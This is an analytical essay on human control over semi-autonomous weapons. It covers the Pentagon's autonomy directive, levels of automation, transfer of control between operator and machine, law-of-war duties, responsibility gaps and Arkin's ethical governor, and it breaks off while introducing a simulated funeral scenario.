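# Machine ethics and transfer of control in the design of semi-autonomous weapon systems

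## What a semi-autonomous weapon is and what has to be decided about it

A semi-autonomous weapon carries out part of an attack by itself after a person has chosen the target. An older example is a missile that steers itself towards the tank a gunner picked out. Newer ones include small armed drones that keep following a vehicle after the pilot has let go of the controls. Engineers and ethicists have proposed two concepts for keeping such weapons lawful and someone answerable for them. The first is machine ethics, in which designers write limits on the use of force into the weapon's software. The second is transfer of control, in which they set rules for when a decision passes between the person and the machine. Anyone who has to judge a design, such as a weapons reviewer, legal adviser or member of parliament, will come across both concepts, but will usually encounter disagreement over terminology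 first.

### Who selects the target

Much of that vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. It classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself but is designed so that operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 edition drops the word "human" before "operator", but the directive's glossary defines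 an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and home in on the target in the final approach. Under the definition, the operator only has to choose the target. She may also choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as one model of tank.

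It is less clear how cohesive a group of targets must be. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. According to the article, this would arguably break the chain of human judgment. That seems right, because an operator who chose a formation did not choose every vehicle that might once have belonged to it.

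The word "intended" also matters, because it means the label depends on what the weapon is meant to do, not on how well it performs. A semi-autonomous weapon that hits the wrong truck because of a fault is still semi-autonomous. The directive calls such a hit an unintended engagement.

These definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised text seems to have become public by early October. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), which covered a congressional hearing on 16 September, still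 cited the 2023 directive as the policy. Readers who rely on the directive's wording may want to check for a newer edition.

### The same hardware in different categories

Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets heading for populated areas. It can determine which rockets to intercept, but it is usually described as needing an operator to approve each launch. Under that arrangement it is semi-autonomous, because a person selects every target. If the same system fired without waiting for approval, while the crew watched and could stop it, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

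Many warships carry Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that serves as the last defence against incoming missiles. A missile that appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds, and the ship spends most of that time using decoys and its own missiles. By the time the gun is needed, nobody has time to approve each shot, so crews can set it to select targets and fire by itself. They can also set it to wait for an order to fire, which makes it semi-autonomous.

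Some guided missiles can stop being semi-autonomous without anyone moving a switch, because their classification depends on what the crew knows about the target area. These missiles find their target only after launch. Under the directive, they still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the area where the missile starts searching. If a crew fires the same missile into a valley that nobody has observed, the missile selects the target itself.

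Policy can likewise limit a weapon's autonomy. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets without help and by some measures could count as autonomous weapons. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against retreating forces, with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer disputes this and says that an operator carries out the drone's strikes. A reviewer needs to see the settings, procedures and training, and to know who can change them in the field, because taking the drone apart could not settle the dispute.

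### In, on and out of the loop

The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting a target and applying force to it the "critical functions" of a weapon, to distinguish them from tasks such as navigation, which raise far fewer objections. Public debate tends to sort weapons by the human's role in these two functions. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can stop it. The first arrangement roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, as Just Security notes, and the second roughly matches the operator-supervised category.

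The match is rough because the phrases originated outside the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis that predates the 2023 edition, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not require a human in the loop. The directive requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean much less than direct human control.

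The phrase has since entered official documents. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV in June 2026 as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes an unpublished American targeting doctrine in which the human in the loop is current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" are expected in the future. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither statement indicates how much that human knows or how many seconds she has to decide. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that a person can make the final decision and still lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

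The word "autonomy" is ambiguous. Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without help. Philosophers since Kant have mostly meant moral autonomy, the capacity to reflect on one's own ends and to accept or reject them for reasons. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can detect an enemy radar and destroy it with no operator involved. It has a lot of operational autonomy but no moral autonomy, because it cannot consider whether destroying the radar is right. British doctrine once set a standard between the two, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. No existing weapon met that standard, so autonomous weapons became a matter for the indefinite future, even though Harpy was already in service.

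We could hold a machine to account as we do a soldier only if it could recognize a reason against what it was doing. More operational autonomy brings it no closer to having that ability, so the people around a weapon are no less responsible when it does more by itself.

### One vehicle and the last 20 seconds

Suppose an operator is watching a road through the camera of an armed drone. She marks one vehicle, within limits her commander has set, and the drone then follows it and completes the attack by itself. She can call off the attack as long as the radio link holds, but the link may fail in the last 20 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle covers nearly 280 metres in that time, enough to turn off the road and into a crowded market.

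The operator here is whoever uses or supervises the weapon during the attack. The commander is whoever decided that it would be used, where, and under what limits. The two may be far apart, and the commander may have decided hours before the attack.

Under the directive, the drone is semi-autonomous, even with the link down, as long as it attacks only the vehicle she marked. The case is hypothetical but plausible. According to Just Security, in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones had enough software on board to continue after losing the radio signal.

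Classifying the weapon correctly leaves most questions about it open. Someone must still decide which tasks the drone performs, which ones the operator keeps, and what the drone must refuse to hit even if she has marked it. They must also decide whether the drone carries on or breaks off when the link drops, a problem the Department of Defense wrote a rule for as early as 2012. Other questions are whether the operator can stop the attack in the time she has, how much of the decision is really hers, and who is responsible if the attack goes wrong. A government must also satisfy itself that the weapon is lawful before fielding it.

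### What the law asks of an attack

Three rules of the law of war apply to the drone's attack, as they would to an attack with a rifle. Their best-known statement is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual contains versions of all three rules.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. They may lawfully target a pickup carrying an enemy mortar crew, for example, but not the identical pickup behind it with a farmer at the wheel.

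Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A single supply truck is a lawful target, yet a commander may not destroy it while it stands next to a full school bus. The rule compares the lives at risk with the military gain, as both appear before the attack. It does not require an army to use no more force than it needs or to answer in kind, though people often read it that way. Because lives and military gain have no common unit, the rule is awkward to turn into software.

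Under the principle of precautions, attackers must take feasible steps to check what they are aiming at and to choose a method and time of attack that spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. They should wait two minutes for the supply truck to clear the school if the delay would sacrifice no military advantage.

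This last rule is hardest to follow with the drone, because the duty to call off a bad attack lasts until impact, but the operator may lose the ability to do so 20 seconds earlier. The law requires only what is feasible, and she cannot feasibly cancel an attack through a dead link. But somebody designed the drone to continue without a link, and somebody chose to launch it where the link was likely to fail. Either decision could have been different. The directive places the duty of care on the people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons, and requires them to follow the law of war.

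### What it means to be responsible

Suppose the vehicle turned into the market while the link was down, and the drone killed a family. Calling someone "responsible" for this can mean several things.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought the deaths about, which includes the operator's mark, the tracking software, the broken link and the driver's turn. It carries no blame, since even a thunderstorm can be causally responsible for a death. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. Legal liability concerns whether a court can punish someone or a state must pay. It can exist without blame, since a state may owe compensation for what its forces did even if no individual soldier is guilty of a crime. The fourth sense is the duty to explain to superiors, investigators or the public what happened and why. A commander can owe that explanation even if she did nothing wrong.

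Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for what happened only if she had some control over it and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and what might follow. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who thought that force and ignorance excuse. Culpable ignorance does not excuse, so an operator who never looked at the second camera cannot excuse herself by saying she did not see the market.

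In the last 20 seconds the drone's operator has no control, and once her picture freezes she no longer knows what is happening. Someone may still be to blame for an earlier decision, such as launching the drone knowing that the link was poor or approving a design that carries on despite a poor link. Sometimes there may be no one who had both enough control and enough knowledge to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

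### Two answers to one question

Machine ethics and transfer of control both respond to the same question: how can a person remain responsible for what a machine does?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own behaviour conform to moral or legal standards. In a weapon, this means software that blocks some uses of force even if the operator has ordered them. The best-known proposal is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. In the drone, a rule might forbid attacks inside an area that the commander has closed, and it would still apply if the radio failed. The software applies a decision that a person made in advance, at moments when no person can act, rather than making a moral judgement of its own. The method therefore depends on foresight, since a rule that protects markets marked on the map does not protect one that nobody marked.

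Transfer of control means passing authority over a decision from human to machine, or back again, under stated conditions. A design has to specify what triggers the handover, who receives the decision, how long that person has to answer, and what the weapon does if no answer comes. A drone, for example, might return the decision to its operator whenever people appear near the target vehicle, and break off the attack if she doesn't respond. This lets a human judge situations the programmers did not foresee, but only if she has enough time and information to decide. If the handover left her two seconds, she would formally have made the decision, but without the time and information needed to blame her for it.

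Once the link has failed, the drone cannot return control to a human, so any restraint must come from its software or from the commander's earlier judgment about whether to launch it.

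## Dividing the work between operator and machine

Someone has to decide which parts of an attack the drone performs before anyone can write limits into its software or determine when it must return control. An early method was to give each task to whichever side did it better, and in 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better. But the operator and the machine share many tasks. If the drone's software outlines the vehicles in the picture and the operator works out which one carries the mortar crew, both have helped identify the target.

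### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled vehicles that search for and recover objects under water. They replaced the choice between human and machine with a scale of ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
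2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if she asks.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether she hears about it.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

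For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator is distracted, the attack does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards, which may help an investigator but gives her no say in the attack.

Giving the whole weapon a single level of autonomy also hides how the operator reached her decision. Suppose one version of the drone sends her everything its camera sees, while another shows her only the vehicles its software has classed as military. Neither attacks until she chooses a target, so a scale based on who decides would rate them the same. But with the second version, she may never see a school bus beside a supply truck, because the software left it out. She could also miss the bus if she received everything, because a drone that flies for hours with several cameras can send more footage than one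 person can watch.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by splitting the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the drone, these correspond to the camera, the software that labels its images, the choice of a target and the flight towards it. In the second drone, analysis is highly automated, even though a person still chooses the target.

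Parasuraman and colleagues propose that a designer set the level of automation for each stage by first considering its effects on the operator: her workload, her awareness of the situation, and whether she becomes complacent or loses her skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. They also point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who no longer searches the road for vehicles has to check the software's search instead.

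Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, accept that models of this kind may not describe what operators do outside the laboratory. A reviewer can still use the four stages as a list of places to look for problems, but shouldn't treat a good score as evidence that operators will perform well.

### Sharkey's levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this research to weapons. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, argued that levels of human supervision would make it clearer who commands a weapon and who is responsible for it than the labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" do. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gave a verdict on each of five levels:

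| Level | Arrangement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
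| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. People think quickly and automatically when they ride a bicycle, and slowly and deliberately when they weigh a difficult decision. When they think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions to fit a story, and don't consider what evidence is missing. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle seems to be an enemy until somebody looks around and sees the wolf among his goats. Someone thinking deliberately would catch the mistake, but deliberation takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

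At level 3, the operator starts with the computer's answer, and in experiments people tend to accept such answers and stop looking for contrary evidence. Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. Sharkey thinks this undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. His example is Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. He rejects level 5 because such a weapon performs both critical functions, selecting and attacking targets, by itself.

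The difference between levels 2 and 3 is smaller than the verdicts on them suggest. A list with one target is already level 3, and Sharkey worries that operators will simply accept the first item on a ranked list. A level 3 operator with ten minutes and a clear view of the surroundings might deliberate better than a level 2 operator with ten seconds. A reviewer should therefore find out how much time and information the operator has, regardless of how many targets the program offers.

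Even so, the levels distinguish between weapons that the American directive groups together. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous at any of the first three levels, since a person decides on the target before the attack in each. Iron Dome is at level 3 when an operator approves each launch. A manufacturer could therefore correctly describe a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it divides the work in a way that Sharkey rejects.

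Level 1 also requires more than having a person choose the target. That person must understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, be able to notice and respond to changes, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. Our drone's operator chose the target herself, but she can meet these conditions only while her link to the drone holds.

### What the machine can do and what it may do

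Iron Dome can select which rockets to intercept, but it has to wait for permission. Human-factors researchers distinguish between these two aspects of autonomy, using "self-sufficiency" for what a machine can do without help and "self-directedness" for what it has authority to do.

An operator or machine may be able to do much more than it is authorized to do. A fighter pilot's rules may forbid him to lock his radar on to a suspicious aircraft because the other side could take the lock as a sign of attack. To protect privacy, commanders may forbid a drone to use some of its cameras. A South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North can reportedly fire by itself, but its owners do not seem to have used it in that mode.

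Restrictions on authority sometimes change the hardware. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the British missile Brimstone. An early version worked only by searching for targets itself, inside an area the crew had designated. That was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

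A machine is dangerous when it has more authority than ability. Allowing a drone to identify vehicles by itself doesn't make it good at identifying them. For each function, a reviewer therefore needs evidence of how well the machine performs it, and a record of who granted the authority and who can extend it. The record becomes more important as software improves, because an update can add an ability to a weapon already in service, and someone may then switch it on without a new decision about whether the machine should have it.

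### Two views of one situation

A more detailed way of dividing the work comes from warships. Each nearby aircraft or vessel appears on the ship's screens as a "track". For each track, the crew has to work out what type of craft it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, whether it poses a threat, and whether to use force against it. These are separate questions because a hostile aircraft that is flying away, for example, may pose no immediate threat.

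De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, found it hard to divide this work by task alone, because a task such as identification must be done for every track and is easy for some tracks and hard for others. They therefore also divided it by object. The operator might let the software identify an unmistakable radar installation and identify the ambiguous contacts herself.

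In their design, the operator and the software each interpret every track, and the system stores the two interpretations separately. The software keeps working on a track while the operator is dealing with it. This allows four settings. At the lowest, the operator can call up the software's interpretation as advice. At the next, the system compares the two interpretations and alerts her when they differ. At the third, the software acts on its interpretation but notifies her so that she can step in. At the highest, it acts without involving her. For the use of force, the two highest settings roughly correspond to Sharkey's levels 4 and 5, so a reviewer needs to know which setting applies to each function.

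Working agreements specify in advance which tasks and objects the machine handles and which the operator keeps. They can reflect how far designers and users trust the software, starting with little automation and allowing more as trust grows. They can also set upper and lower limits on automation, so the machine doesn't take over a decision the operator meant to keep.

Supporters of this approach have proposed it for armed drones and call it partnership. They reject the argument that people should be removed from the decision altogether because they decide badly under stress. People can reason from basic principles about a situation that nobody prepared for, while software is better at applying the same test thousands of times. The case for partnership also rested partly on a mid-2010s assessment that machines could not interpret complicated human behaviour, so a reviewer should want current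 evidence before accepting or rejecting a division of work on that basis.

The partnership mainly aims to protect the operator's "moral perception", meaning her knowledge of the facts that bear on whether an attack is right. Suppose she marks a pickup and takes some dark shapes beside it for shadows, while the drone's software classifies them as four people. Comparing her assessment with the software's would alert her to the difference, and she would look again before attacking. She might also correct the software if it mistook a surveyor's tripod for a mortar.

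Comparing the operator's assessment with the software's only works if the two are reasonably independent. If each misses a bystander one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss him one time in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss him one time in ten, and the comparison adds nothing. The drone's operator and its software depend on the same camera, so a frozen picture or a wall in the way can mislead both. The operator may also see the software's assessment before she has formed her own, and then her agreement is little evidence that it is correct. The display should therefore withhold the software's assessment until she has recorded hers, at least when there is time.

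Supporters also argue that working agreements keep a human responsible, because the operator answers for the terms on which she delegated work to the machine. They acknowledge, but do not resolve, the problems of foresight and negligence this raises. A more basic problem is that the machine has promised nothing and the operator may have had little influence over the terms, although the word "agreement" suggests that the two negotiated them. If the manufacturer chose the settings and she accepted them at the start of her shift, much of the responsibility for them belongs to the manufacturer and to the commander who approved their use. An agreement should record who set each term, who may change it and who changed it before the attack.

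### What eight officers can show

The main evidence for the design comes from an experiment by De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010), described in *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*. Eight naval officers worked in a realistic simulation of a command centre, where the system could shift work between an officer and the software as conditions changed. De Greef and colleagues reported an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios with irregular opponents, and found no negative side effects. The officers liked the working agreements, especially under pressure, and were relieved to leave the easier tasks to the machine. Some said they didn't fully agree with the machine's interpretation but accepted and respected it.

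A test with eight people can show that trained officers can use such a system and that it can help them in a demanding simulation, but it is too small to rule out a serious but uncommon side effect. If a problem affected one officer in ten, the chance that none of the eight would experience it would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it affected three in ten, the chance would still be about 6%.

The experiment also tested the whole system, including the mechanism that shifted work back and forth, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the working agreements. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily mean more lawful targeting, since an officer who gets through more tracks in an hour may be no better at noticing the civilian airliner among them. The comment about respecting an interpretation one disagrees with is hard to assess for the same reason. It may reflect healthy teamwork or an early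 sign of deference.

### One hundred seconds

Requiring a person to approve every use of force is hardest in defence against anti-ship missiles. The missile described earlier, flying at 300 metres a second, gives the ship 100 seconds to respond. If an officer takes 15 seconds to check a recommendation, the missile comes 4.5 kilometres closer. She has time for a few such checks while the ship is still using its decoys and missiles. Over the last 3 kilometres, she has 10 seconds in total, including the time the weapon needs to work.

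Navies train officers to make decisions at this pace, and the partnership's supporters accept full autonomy only for the last-resort guns. They point out that there is too little time for a person to decide, and that these guns are better than people at recognising and hitting an incoming missile. Requiring a person to approve each burst would add delay without improving the judgment.

A shortage of time would not be enough to justify leaving the decision to the machine. A ship's gun defending against a missile fires at an object with no one aboard, usually over open water, and the crew may die if it holds fire. A drone's operator may also have only 20 seconds, but her target has people in it and is driving past other people, and breaking off usually means a missed opportunity. The attacking commander can also create the shortage of time himself, by sending a drone beyond the reach of a reliable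 link, whereas the ship's captain has no say in when the missile arrives.

Iron Dome shows that defence doesn't always require full autonomy. The rockets it intercepts usually give an operator more time than an anti-ship missile does, but they may come in larger numbers. The operator could let the software track them all and still approve the interceptor launches herself, as long as there weren't too many for her to handle.

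### One standard or several

Sharkey's guidelines apply one standard to every weapon, with no exception for a ship's guns, so they would rule out both the last-resort gun on automatic and Iron Dome with an operator approving each launch. The Dutch government has favoured a different single standard, under which commanders exercise control mainly when they plan an attack. That may suit an attack on a bridge that planners have already found and mapped, but it suits a moving target much less well. And while a drone circles for hours, families may return to an area that was empty when the commander approved the mission.

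Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, think that any single standard for human control will be too loose for some weapons or too strict for others. In every case, they want human control to stop the weapon's failures from harming civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a person makes the life-and-death decisions. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates, and how it works.

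They start from a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels and make the first two the default. Lower levels of control are permissible only as exceptions that states have agreed on internationally:

- Level 3 may be enough where planners chose the target in advance and a person confirms that nothing has changed. It may also be enough in places such as deserts or the high seas, if no civilians are there.
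- Level 4 may be enough for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which protects sites against incoming shells and rockets.
- Level 5 is incompatible with proper human control, unless limits on space and time are so tight that a person has in effect still chosen the targets.

Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as circling in search of targets, learned decision-making or operating in a swarm, are reasons to give humans more control.

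A single standard is easier to explain than one with exceptions, and harder to evade, because people can argue about whether a weapon qualifies for an exception. The word "defensive" is particularly flexible. Patriot is a defensive system, yet it killed three allied airmen because friendly aircraft were flying in the same sky as enemy missiles. A reviewer should therefore suspend the defensive exception when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. With that condition, the graded standard seems preferable to Sharkey's, since navies are unlikely to support a rule that forbids a ship to defend itself in the last ten seconds before it is hit.

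The drone qualifies for none of the exceptions, because it attacks an inhabited vehicle that turned up during the mission, and there are civilians nearby. So the default applies, and the operator must choose the target herself. The graded standard is less helpful once she has chosen. Amoroso and Tamburrini put weapons that lock on to a target chosen by a person at level 1, their highest level of control. The drone would stay at level 1 for its last 20 seconds, even though the operator could no longer see the vehicle or call off the attack. Sharkey's version of level 1 is a better guide here because it requires a way to abort.

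### Limits on target, area and time

Levels describe who chooses the target. Other limits are needed to control what can happen between that choice and the strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes three kinds. The first restricts the weapon itself, including its types of target, its tasks, where and how long it operates, and its effects, and provides a way to deactivate it. The second restricts the surroundings, for example by allowing the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third allows a person to supervise the weapon and intervene.

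Boulanin and colleagues proposed the three kinds of limit for autonomous weapons, whose users don't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. They hold that the law requires a user to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them. The drone's operator does know what it will strike, but she loses the third kind of limit when the link fails, so the first two must be enough to limit the drone's effects.

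A commander can sometimes work out a limit on duration from the map. If the nearest market is 200 metres down the road, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will reach it in about 14 seconds, and one travelling at 70 will reach it in about 10. The commander would have to set the limit for the fastest plausible driver and leave a margin for error. This keeps the strike away from the market but does not protect a cyclist riding past the vehicle, so the commander still has to judge beforehand whether the road is quiet enough.

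The hardest functions to assign are those whose technical names conceal a choice of target. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people should make every moral decision, while machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo that hits the ship it was fired at only carries out a decision. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a particular type of ship is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classes as a threat is even further from only carrying out a decision. The paper acknowledges that nobody can draw the boundary precisely.

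Software that tracks a target chosen by the operator can end up choosing one itself. Suppose the marked pickup drives under a bridge and two identical pickups come out. If the software follows one of them, it has selected a target, even though the manual may call this "reacquisition". The operator should make that choice, and if she can't, the drone no longer has a marked target to attack.

For the drone, a reasonable division would look like this:

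| Function | Who performs it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the permitted type of target, area and duration | Commander | The operator may tighten these limits but not loosen them |
| Filming the road | Drone | The operator can always see the unfiltered picture |
| Picking out vehicles and people | Operator and drone, separately | The display shows differences once the operator has recorded her own view |
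| Deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target | Operator | The software's view serves only as a check |
| Weighing the expected harm to civilians | Operator, within the commander's limits | She has time to examine the surroundings |
| Marking the target | Operator | She marks one particular vehicle |
| Following the marked vehicle | Drone | It stays within the limits on area and duration |
| Finding the vehicle again after losing sight of it | Operator | The drone may suggest a match but may not act on it |
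| Making the final approach | Drone | It attacks only the marked vehicle |
| Calling off the attack | Operator, while the link holds | She needs nobody's approval to stop |

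## Writing ethical limits into the weapon's software

The division of work described above would not stop the drone from attacking an ambulance that the operator had marked by mistake. Machine ethics would add a check between her order and the attack. Proposals differ in how many limits the software should enforce and how much it has to work out for itself.

### Three ways to build ethics into a machine

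The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, classified machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. His weakest category takes in anything whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Every weapon belongs there, so the category does not help a reviewer. The other three are more useful:

- Implicit ethical agents are safe by construction. Their designers build in a fixed reaction, such as a cockpit alarm that sounds near the ground or a cash machine's daily limit on withdrawals.
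- Explicit ethical agents apply general moral principles to many kinds of situation and work out what to do when the principles conflict. Moor's examples come from fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and thoughts about the world. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

A drone that cannot attack inside an area the commander has closed is an implicit agent. Arkin's ethical governor is closer to an explicit agent because it stores legal rules as logical statements and checks them against the facts. It is a modest example, since its designers decided in advance which rules take priority. None of the proposals below tries to build a full moral agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, adds that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. A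 list of closed areas begins to look like a set of principles once it includes hospitals, schools and places where people are surrendering.

Moor wanted designers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents too ambitious and implicit ones too limited. That preference is open to doubt for weapons, because a simple built-in limit is much easier to inspect and test than a system that weighs principles against one another. Moor also distinguished between making a decision well and being the right one to make it. Someone may prefer to choose her own dinner even if a robot is good at choosing it for her. So even strong evidence that software makes good decisions about attacks would not settle whether it should make them.

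Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed these categories as a tool for regulators under the European Union's AI Act. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a weapons reviewer can't use its classifications.

### The ethical governor

Arkin set out his design in a 2007 technical report, as part of research funded by the US Army Research Office. He hypothesized that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. The report describes its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). Arkin and his colleagues later built a prototype, which *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes in detail.

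The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the parts of the weapon that carry it out. In Arkin's notation, ρ is the response that the weapon's control software proposes in a situation Sᵢ, and P is the set of all possible responses. One subset of P, written P_l-unethical, contains every lethal response that breaks a rule. The governor has to ensure that

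ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

meaning that the response the weapon carries out is never in that subset. If the proposed response is in it, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ø, which means that the weapon does not fire. It also notifies the operator of the rule at issue.

This notation only restates the aim. The hard part is determining whether a particular attack breaks a rule, which the prototype does in stages:

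1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks that the target's identification is certain enough. If λ is the level of certainty and τ the threshold for the mission, λ must reach τ. Otherwise the weapon may look again but may not fire.
3. It checks the prohibitions, C_Forbidden, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its forces may use force). A single breach blocks the attack.
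4. It checks the obligations, C_Obligate, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one of them must require the attack.
5. It searches the available ways of attacking for one that is likely to succeed with the least harm to civilians. It then compares the remaining harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance.
6. It permits the attack if every check succeeds, and otherwise suppresses it.

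The whole procedure runs only while the weapon has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has assumed responsibility.

Because the prohibitions come first, an urgent order cannot outweigh them. The fourth stage differs from the law of war, which permits attacks on lawful targets but almost never requires them. The governor fires only if it finds an obligation to fire. A soldier can choose whether to attack an enemy truck, but the governor treats every truck as either a target it must attack or one it must not. This makes the weapon cautious if the rules of engagement oblige it to attack very little, but if they require it to attack all enemy convoys, only the listed prohibitions can restrain it.

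The fifth stage shows what happens when proportionality becomes software. The prototype rated a target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and sorted the expected harm to civilians into four bands:

| Military necessity | Greatest civilian harm permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

These values were hypothetical, but any working version would need similar ones. Somebody has weighed lives against military advantage in advance, for a whole class of targets, and the software only looks up the result. The last row also permits "high" harm without an upper limit, but the law contains no such blanket permission.

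A reviewer can use this to find the people who should answer for a refusal or a permission, whether they rated the target, filled in the table, set τ or translated the law into prohibitions. The prototype required two people to authorise any change to the rules that came from the law. A real weapon should also record who chose the other settings, because an entry in that table can lead to as many deaths as an order to fire.

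### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype in a computer simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an armed drone patrols a fixed route. It is allowed to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated zones. Because these targets matter little, its attacks may cause only very limited harm to civilians. The drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones.

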